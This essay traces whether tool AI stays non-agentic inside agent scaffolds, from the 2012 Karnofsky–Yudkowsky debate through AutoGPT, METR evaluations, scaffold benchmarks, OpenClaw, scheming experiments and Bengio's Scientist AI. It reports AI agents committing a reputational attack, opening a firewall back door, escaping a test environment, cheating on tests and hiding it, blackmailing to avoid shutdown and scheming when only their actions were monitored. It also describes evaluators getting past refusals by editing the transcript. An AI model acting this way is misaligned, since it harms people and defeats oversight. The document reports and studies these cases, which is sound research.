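# Can tool AI stay non-agentic once users wrap it in agent scaffolds?

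## What makes a system a tool, a scaffold or an agent

Tool AI computes and displays information or advice and leaves every action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. Since at least 2011, researchers who fear that people could lose control of very capable agents have argued over whether tools would be safer to build and whether a tool would remain a tool after release.

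A route planner such as Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver may follow, adjust or ignore. If someone connects the planner to a car that drives the highest-scoring route, the route-finding code and the scores stay the same, but the combined system now acts in the world. One can say that the planner has become an agent, or that somebody has built an agent that contains a planner. Much of the disagreement about Tool AI comes from confusing these two claims.

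A model is a trained neural network without the software around it. A scaffold is software that gives a model a goal, memory and tools, acts on the model's outputs and feeds the results back to it. The program AutoGPT did this with a language model in 2023. Wrapping a model means putting it in a scaffold.

### Karnofsky's two lists

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for Tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making future AI "friendly" to human interests. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part, which depends on two short lists of instructions.

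| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Find the action A that scores highest on parameter P, given data set D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user A, its likely consequences and the runners-up | Execute A |

A program that follows the tool's list of instructions computes a maximum, but none of those instructions is to bring that maximum about. Karnofsky therefore thought that describing such a program as wanting anything was a category error, and he saw no reason to expect the information it displayed to be deceptive. Even gathering data, which looks like an action, can be left to a person. The tool treats its data, D, as fixed and recommends collecting more where that would help.

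He also claimed that programmers can separate the two steps in "most/all modern software". IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it can equally well list its top candidates with a score beside each.

If a programmer can replace the "execute" step with "display", someone else can put "execute" back. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already reached this point by email. Karnofsky had written his imagined program as a loop that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it, keeps the best so far, and reports the best one at the end. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, replied that anyone could put a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal on top. His example, a scaffold described twelve years before AutoGPT, was a program that repeatedly queries the tool about which packets to send over the internet to reduce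 the oxygen in the atmosphere.

When Tallinn asked whether extending a tool AI into an agent would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." His defence of tool AI depended on how people would behave. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about a greedy or malicious owner who reads the advice and follows it. He thought people who would build agents to win a race for power would ignore safety theory anyway, and that security measures were needed to stop them. Gwern Branwen's later essay on tool AIs argues that economic competition also pushes people to build agents.

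### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He first argued that a tool and an agent would be far more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour. A planner good enough to matter needs a predictive model of the world, a way to find the user within that model, and a grasp of what the user wants. Meeting these requirements is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build, and it is still necessary when a person carries out the plan. He wrote that supposing specialists in safe agents would have nothing to offer on tools was like supposing that someone who optimises orange sales could not do the same for bananas.

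Yudkowsky next objected to the word "display", which sounds harmless in English. Written as something a program could do, it means roughly that the program models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and chooses the explanation accordingly. The program is then optimising over a person's mind. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example assumes a program that picks its answer for the effect the answer will have. Karnofsky meant the display to come from a fixed routine with no such target, which is plainly possible for a road map but much less clearly so for a plan with thousands of unfamiliar steps.

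A real planner also cannot try every action, although Karnofsky's loop does so on paper. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. A general planner would return a good answer, but which one would depend on quirks of the search that the user never specified.

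It is hard for people to check the plans of a system much cleverer than they are. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as promised. After a dozen such answers, the user is trusting the system without checking. A laboratory can still make the protein and test it before any patient takes it. People can do a reasonable job of approving plans they do not understand when a trial is inexpensive and they can undo it. They cannot rely on trials when a plan allows only one attempt or its harm appears late, and those are the plans for which a human check would matter most.

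Yudkowsky also denied that advice is the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that present them with a choice. He thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing Tool AI, since neither of the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had proposed it as the obvious answer. He concluded that judging whether the idea was safe would itself take full-time specialists.

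In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed how the proposal would apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's best policy, printing it in readable form and implementing it only after inspection. Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing readable to print, because AIXI predicts its own sense data by summing over a vast set of programs, and nobody knows what the quantities inside those programs stand for. Karnofsky answered that he could not read a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but the map is still a good interface. The exchange more or less ended there, with the two still disagreeing about what ordinary software shows about much more capable software.

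### Could the best plan be to build an agent?

A tool might also recommend being turned into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) imagined asking a tool for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by making the conversion a side effect or by having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

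Commenters objected that this argument assumes the agency it sets out to derive, since a tool is passive by default and will stop if told to do a finite task and stop. Others replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. Both sides are partly right. A search over plans can return "make this program an agent" without any motive, much as a route planner can return a motorway without liking motorways. Armstrong also suggested that the tool might mislead people about the plan. That would require a preference about what happens after the answer, and he made the suggestion conditional on how someone had programmed the tool's preferences. Without such a preference, a person still has to carry out the plan, and the remaining danger is that they don't see what it amounts to, or do see and go ahead.

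### Oracles, and Karnofsky's change of mind

An oracle is a system whose makers restrict it to answering questions. Karnofsky's tool fits that definition, and in 2011 he called it a form of oracle. By 2012 he wanted to keep the two apart, because the oracles he had read about were still agents. Some were hostile agents that people hoped to confine. Others had a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the system tries to raise) carefully designed so that they were "wishing" to answer helpfully. His tool had no utility function driving it. Karnofsky's term "tool", unlike "oracle", describes how a system works internally as well as what it outputs.

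In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that restricting an AI's outputs would be enough to make it safe. An oracle with goals might manipulate its questioners or seize resources to compute better answers, and an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner enormous power. He also worried that a tool running a sufficiently powerful search might find solutions that nobody intended, or begin to manage its own work as an agent would, for instance by acquiring more hardware.

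The debate over *Superintelligence* helped to change Karnofsky's mind. He had once thought the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate for explaining why so few experts worried about AI (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*). But he saw no AI researchers using an argument like his in that debate, as he explained in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for the results its outputs achieve. He thought this kind of training might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, which he had earlier guessed would generally be possible.

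He still thought the tool approach had potential, but with a greater risk of being infeasible. He was giving up the idea that tools are the default way to build AI, and conceding much of Yudkowsky's point about unreadable plans. This does not affect the claim that a tool, if somebody managed to build one, would be safer than an agent.

### Agency by degrees

Karnofsky's lists sort programs into two categories. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a matter of degree because it wants to design a system with very little of it, called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures agency on three dimensions, which also appear in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

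Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and includes memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, so removing any one of them should remove much of the risk. With no affordances, even a brilliant system with goals cannot affect the world. With no goals, it has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. (A screen that people read is an affordance too, if a narrow one, and this is where Yudkowsky's worry about explanations fits in.)

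A scaffold directly changes affordances and goal-directedness. It connects the model's outputs to a browser, a command line or a car, and it supplies a written goal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the result explicit agency. A loop keeps prompting the model to act until the task is done, and the agency is visible in the system's design. As Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge, a language model that has no goals as a predictor of text can easily acquire goal-directedness this way. Humans are agents, so when a prompt sets a goal, a likely continuation reads like the work of an agent. A scaffold changes intelligence less, because the network itself stays the same, although an external memory counts as some gain under LawZero's definition.

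Chess is a good test of these definitions because Fornasiere and colleagues say a chess engine is goal-directed, since it prefers winning to losing, but an ordinary classifier is not. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) turned a classifier into a chess player. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion labelled examples. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to sort moves into 128 bands by win percentage. The network outputs only a rating. It played no games in training and received no reward for winning.

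To get a player, they added one rule. For a board *s*, rate every legal move *a* and play the one with the highest expected win percentage *Z*:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}[Z \mid s, a]$$

With that rule and no search through future moves, the system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was 2299.

A system that uses a chess network to rate moves is Tool AI if it shows the ratings to a person. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes how professionals have long used chess programs to prepare for their games. If the system plays the top-rated move automatically, it is an agent, though only within chess. The network is the same in both cases. Changing "max" to "min" in the rule that picks the move would make the system play to lose, so the preference for winning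 is in the rule. This may not hold for other models, because the chess network learned from numbers about positions, whereas a language model learns from text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals.

To say that a system "stays non-agentic" can mean any of three things, and the chess network gives a different result for each:

- **The model has no goals.** This holds for the chess network, before and after anyone adds the rule.
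- **The deployed system takes no actions.** This holds while the ratings go to a screen and fails once the rule plays the moves. It is up to whoever runs the system.
- **Nobody can build an agent from it.** This is false. Ruoss and colleagues released the network's weights to the public, and the missing part is one line long.

Under Karnofsky's proposal, the deployed system would take no actions. Tallinn used his master program to point out that somebody else could deploy the same system differently.

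## What a scaffold adds to a language model

Tallinn's master program needed a planner that could answer questions about almost any action, and in 2011 nobody had one. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could at least write a plausible next step for whatever goal a user typed in. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company, published a program called AutoGPT on GitHub. Around the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, posted a simpler one called BabyAGI. Both programs wrapped a model that OpenAI had already trained, without changing the model itself.

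Wrapping GPT-4 in a scaffold turned out to be easy and tempting, contrary to what Karnofsky had expected for Google Maps. Nakajima, an investor who was new to GitHub, was surprised to find other developers running his code (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). His original version had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, respond to the first, add new tasks based on that response and reorder the list, but it did not act on the responses. Within weeks, other developers had released versions that took actions on the internet.

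### The loop, turn by turn

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes the loop that these programs share. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wrote it at METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

1. The code sends the model a prompt that contains a goal and a list of permitted commands.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by one command.
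3. The code finds the command in that text and runs it.
4. The code adds the command and its result to the prompt, then sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The loop ends when the model writes the command for returning an answer, or when someone stops it. METR's illustration was a request to summarise a file called info.txt. Such a task might take three turns:

| Turn | What the model does | What the code does |
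|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a command to list the files in the folder | Runs it and adds the list of files to the prompt |
| 2 | Writes a command to print info.txt | Runs it and adds the contents of the file to the prompt |
| 3 | Writes a summary inside a "return" command | Passes the summary to the user and ends the loop |

The model only produces text, and the file is accessed by code that contains nothing about how to summarise it. If the programmer changed step 3 so that the code printed each command and waited for a person to run it, the result would be close to Karnofsky's tool.

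The model also keeps nothing from one turn to the next. It can follow a plan because the code resends the history each turn. That history must fit within a limit, which was about 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) for one version of GPT-4 that METR used. METR's simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions when it ran out of room. BabyAGI used an outside database, which Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes as its memory. The database stores each result as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the code can look up the results closest to the current task and paste them into the prompt.

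### What the first agents could do

AutoGPT reached the top of GitHub's rankings in about two weeks. People used programs like it to look for sales leads, research products, prepare for podcasts and debug software. Users complained that AutoGPT strayed from the task, left things half finished, or repeated a step until somebody stopped it. OpenAI charged for every request, so a program stuck in a loop could run up a large bill. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had led the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that such bills were the most immediate risk.

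Agents struggle with long tasks partly because errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and failed steps are never repaired, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds 36% of the time and a hundred-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, those figures rise to 82% and 37%. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success, but it shows why a model that writes good single answers can still make a poor agent.

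Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one version of Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a real, consenting student's university login by email fraud. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. The best agent completed all four of these tasks. No agent completed any of the other eight, which included creating a usable Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a rented server.

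The email fraud run shows how errors accumulate. The scaffold let the model hand parts of the work to fresh copies of itself. The first copy's instructions didn't mention that the student was at Harvard, so the copy researched a different person with the same name, and the model based the email on that research. It then built an unconvincing fake login page from a written summary of the real one. After more than a hundred actions, the agent was repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site.

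In the same run, the model refused to continue ten times. METR's staff wanted to test ability rather than willingness, so they replaced sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" with one in which the model promised to make a plan, which was usually enough to get it to continue. Whoever controls a scaffold also controls the record of what the model has supposedly written, so a refusal is easy to remove. The standing prompt for the simplest agent also included an ultimate goal, "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible."

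Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results did not establish an upper limit on what the same models could do with better scaffolds or further training. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version did in a nearly identical scaffold, which suggests that further training may help.

### Same model, different scaffold

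Researchers separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's by keeping one fixed and changing the other. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems based on reports from GitHub. A system solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests.

*SWE-agent*, a scaffold from 2024, gave a model a command line, a file editor and search tools, and let it work in a loop. Its rival Agentless used a fixed sequence of steps in which the model never chose what to do next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o scored 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless. These figures come from separate reports rather than a controlled comparison, but GPT-4o seems to have repaired more software when ordinary code chose the steps than when the model did. Changing the model could matter more, since a version of SWE-agent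 scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4.

By 2026 researchers could run such comparisons with much stronger models, and they usually called the scaffold a "harness". In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) put seven models in three scaffolds. One, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line and doesn't shorten a long history. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old material. Liu and Han also repeated identical runs, because an agent that solves a problem once may fail on it the next time.

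A strong model seems to need very little scaffolding to repair software. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 problems, depending on the scaffold, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15. On a larger set of easier problems, the success rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

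A scaffold can also lower a model's score. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, a gap linked to OpenCode not letting the model finish answers that hit the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on harder tasks. They ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the percentage solved.

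| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 to 27 points, less than the 43 to 54 points between the best and worst models in the same scaffold. Each score comes from one run per task, and Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The smaller gaps in the table may therefore be due to chance, but Claude's drop from 57% to 30% is less likely to be.

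The logs show some causes of these differences. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs across two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. In one case, Kimi K3 completed a design, issued the same malformed edit four times, and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, 180 of the 192 responses to a problem were repairs that the model began itself. The scaffold had to report the failure in a form that the model could use.

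Results on another set of tasks were also mixed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested each model on 570 cases, using both a scaffold associated with its developer and a neutral one, Inspect. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its own scaffold than with Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower. Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference.

### Training a model to act

AutoGPT's users tried to make agents reliable by improving the code around GPT-4. Developers later made much larger gains by training the model on the agent loop. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) shows this clearly because the scaffold, modelled on SWE-agent, stayed the same while the network inside it changed.

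The researchers started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model its developer had trained to follow instructions and released for anyone to download. In the scaffold, it solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, often failing because it wrote commands in the wrong format. The researchers then ran it ten times on each of 7,249 other software problems and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. After they trained the model to imitate those attempts, leaving out the steps with formatting errors, its score rose to 20%.

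Reinforcement learning came next. For each problem the model made ten complete attempts, each a long series of commands and results. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it failed, with a deduction for taking too many steps. The training program then compared each attempt's reward *R* with the average for its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

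Here *R̄* is the group's average reward, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *δ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If three of ten attempts pass and none is too long, each success gets about +1.5 and each failure about −0.7. Training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failures less likely. It gives every command in an attempt the same credit, so the model can learn to run a dull check early because doing so tends to lead to a pass forty steps later. If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, the group provides no training signal, so the program discards it.

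The score reached 39%. Before any of this training, the model had solved 31% of the problems at least once in ten tries, so part of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. The benefit varies, and in *SWE-Master* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning against automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude Code had been on sale for nine months when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that he had corrected the agent too often to rely on it every day with earlier models, but that its default result was generally right with the new one. He is only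 one programmer, and Anthropic had also been improving Claude Code, but his experience fits the measurements.

Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on the logs of one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower when researchers moved them to another.

### What a predictor can do in the loop

The best agents of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a scaffold can do for a pure predictor, because their developers trained the models to act. A better test uses a base model, a predictor that has learned only to continue text. *APTBench* (2025) described running base models on complete agent tasks as infeasible, since they struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges, but Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran them on such tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*.

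The scaffold left the base model's weights unchanged and presented the task as a log for the model to continue, with reasoning, commands and results in marked blocks. Each log opened with a few steps by a model that had been through further training. These steps might show the project's layout but never the solution. If the base model tried to finish without changing any code, or repeated a command, the scaffold gave one short hint.

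Six base models solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, depending on the model and the scaffold. The top figure matches what Golubev and colleagues reached with reinforcement learning a year earlier, though with a newer model and a helpful start. The models solved far fewer problems reliably. The model that scored 39% solved 62% of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.8% every time. A weaker model solved 24% at least once and none every time.

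Base models may also have been trained on a good deal of text about how agents work. Qin and colleagues tested a model of their own at several stages of its training. It scored 10% before its training text included records resembling agents' work, and 27% at the end of the stage that introduced them. The same stage taught it to handle longer documents, so the records may not explain the whole gain. The model was still a predictor throughout, with no reward for what its outputs achieved, but some of its training text resembled an agent's work.

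Training for results may change how an agent behaves as well as how often it succeeds. Liu and Han had to cut their agents off from the internet after the agents fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Qin and colleagues found little of this kind of cheating among base models. The two set-ups differ, and a weaker agent may be worse at finding the answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

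A scaffold alone can thus turn a good modern predictor into an agent that is sometimes useful but unreliable. This disproves the claim that nobody can build an agent from such a predictor. People who want a better agent can also train the model. Golubev and colleagues, who worked outside the company that made their model, did this using its published weights and a public collection of problems.

### OpenClaw

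When scaffolds next became popular, users had access to models that were far better at taking actions. In late 2025, the software developer Peter Steinberger released Clawdbot, a free program he later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It runs on the user's computer and connects a model of the user's choice to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The model can read and edit files, run commands and control a web browser.

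In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard described choosing Claude as the model and sending the program voice memos to transcribe. It downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it and saved the text to his desktop. He later told it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called him as he was finishing the article. AutoGPT's users had hoped for help with tasks like these in 2023. METR's agents, given an account with a phone service, had earlier managed a call in two of four attempts.

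About two months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Stars measure interest better than use, but many people were running the program day and night on computers they had bought for it. *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports over 1,800 exposed installations that leaked passwords and access keys. An assistant like this needs access to private files and accounts to be useful, so a badly secured installation gives an intruder the same access.

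In February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, apparently run by OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Willison (2026) recounts that the account later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh described the episode as an AI trying to bully its way into software by attacking his reputation.

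Somebody had installed the program, chosen a model and given it the means to publish. When Willison wrote on 12 February, it was unclear whether that person was watching the agent, and Shambaugh had asked them to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Some programmers doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but pointed out that its owner could just as easily have told it to. If nobody told it to, the model wrote the attack as one more step after its code was rejected, and the scaffold published it as it would have run any other command.

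## Whether a predictor in a scaffold has goals of its own

If the attack in the matplotlib incident was unprompted, the aim came from the model, not the scaffold. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. One of its examples comes from Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a back door in the company's firewall and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency.

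LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. A model first learns to continue text written by people, who have goals, and it picks up some of their tendencies, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then strengthens its tendency to plan towards a result. A pure predictor is trained without reinforcement learning, but it might still acquire goals from the text it learns to continue, or from the scaffold.

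### From search to unchosen goals

One argument for expecting trouble extends a point in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky:

1. Good answers to hard questions require a search for plans that would work.
2. Such a search already steers towards an outcome.
3. A scaffold carries out the plan, so the steering takes effect in the world.
4. The combined system therefore pursues goals that nobody chose.

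The first three steps produce only a system that pursues the goal its user typed in. Step 4 requires the system to have other goals too. It might develop subgoals, such as getting money or avoiding shutdown, because they help with almost any goal, or training might have left the model with goals of its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, now puts more weight on training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, because longer tasks require more initiative. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid it. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning,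 so their behavior is evidence about training for results, not about prediction alone.

Step 2 looks weaker if a language model is a simulator, as the pseudonymous writer janus argued in a 2022 essay. On this view, a predictor produces whatever character the text so far makes likely. If the text introduces a general, the continuation contains plans for victory because generals make such plans, but the model would write the general's defeat just as readily. The goals belong to the character, so a model could write out a search for a plan without preferring the outcome itself. This is less reassuring for the system as a whole, because the scaffold runs the character's commands, and the character may have goals that the user never mentioned.

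Defenders of step 4 often cite coherence theorems. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Violating the axioms can lead to a sure loss. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, will pay for each swap and end up with the original item. Yudkowsky and others infer that very capable systems will come to look like utility maximisers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that every behaviour maximises some utility function, including one that assigns the highest value to exactly that behaviour, so the theorem doesn't imply that a system will seek power. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid sure losses, for instance by never taking an option worse than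 one it has already turned down. A predictor's probabilities should also be consistent with each other, but this requires no preference about what happens. The theorems therefore don't settle whether step 4 holds, which depends on how people train and use a particular system.

### Experiments on prompts and scaffolds

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested how often agents schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their users would not want. They built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. They then varied the model, its instructions, its tools, the stakes, the oversight and how much the agent could influence the outcome.

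Without added encouragement, the agents almost never schemed. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Instructions the researchers wrote to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but passages from the scaffolds of real products rarely did. An ordinary scaffold therefore seems to add much less scheming than a prompt designed to provoke it.

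*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless short task, some files and a set of tools. The researchers could add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, a threat of replacement, a hint about how to pursue the goal, or a statement about which parts of the agent's work would be monitored. The long-term goal had the strongest effect and sharply raised the rate of scheming in all five models, although some scheming occurred without any of these additions. Qwen models schemed in nearly every case after a light hint, whereas o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. Stating that only the agents' actions would be monitored, and not their reasoning, made several of the commercial models scheme more.

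These results don't show how often models scheme in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a trial that included both a long-term goal and a hint. The experimenters also wrote the goal into the prompt, which is explicit agency, so the main result shows how far models will go, and what they will hide, to serve a goal somebody gave them.

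A 2025 Anthropic experiment comes closer to showing a goal that nobody requested. According to LawZero, the researchers put several leading models in charge of a fictional company's email, which contained material for blackmail, and then threatened to shut them down. The models resorted to blackmail. Claude stopped when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first, so a prompt can also suppress the behaviour.

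None of these experiments tested a pure predictor. The models were commercial or instruction-following systems that their developers had trained beyond prediction, and o1, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro had been through extensive reinforcement learning. A prompt can bring out or suppress scheming in such models, but these experiments can't establish whether it would do the same in a model that had only learned to predict.

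### How Scientist AI is meant to avoid goals

Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to block step 4. Its core is a predictor that should have no goals, and any goal the system needs goes into scaffold code that people can inspect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical case. Given a statement *y* and context *x*, the predictor returns *Q(y | x)*, an estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the data.

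The first safeguard is in the data. An ordinary language model trained on many repetitions of "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely to write it. Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, proofs and the like would enter as facts. The predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why the person made it. A sentence such as "I must not be shut down" then becomes evidence about its author, and the predictor gets no reward for talking that way. Bengio and colleagues specify what this separation of claims from facts must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

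The second safeguard, consequence-invariance, concerns rewards. Training scores the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction accurate by throwing the match. A system trained to be accurate about the future could also learn to bring about what it predicts, on a larger scale. The safeguard still allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, because this does not reward it for causing those effects.

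Bengio and colleagues also express this requirement as a symmetry. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of its going up, anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number by choosing which forecast to publish. Consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, so it can't steer the number towards +5 without steering equally towards −5. But it could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much the rule protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

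### The 2026 bound

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Their theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

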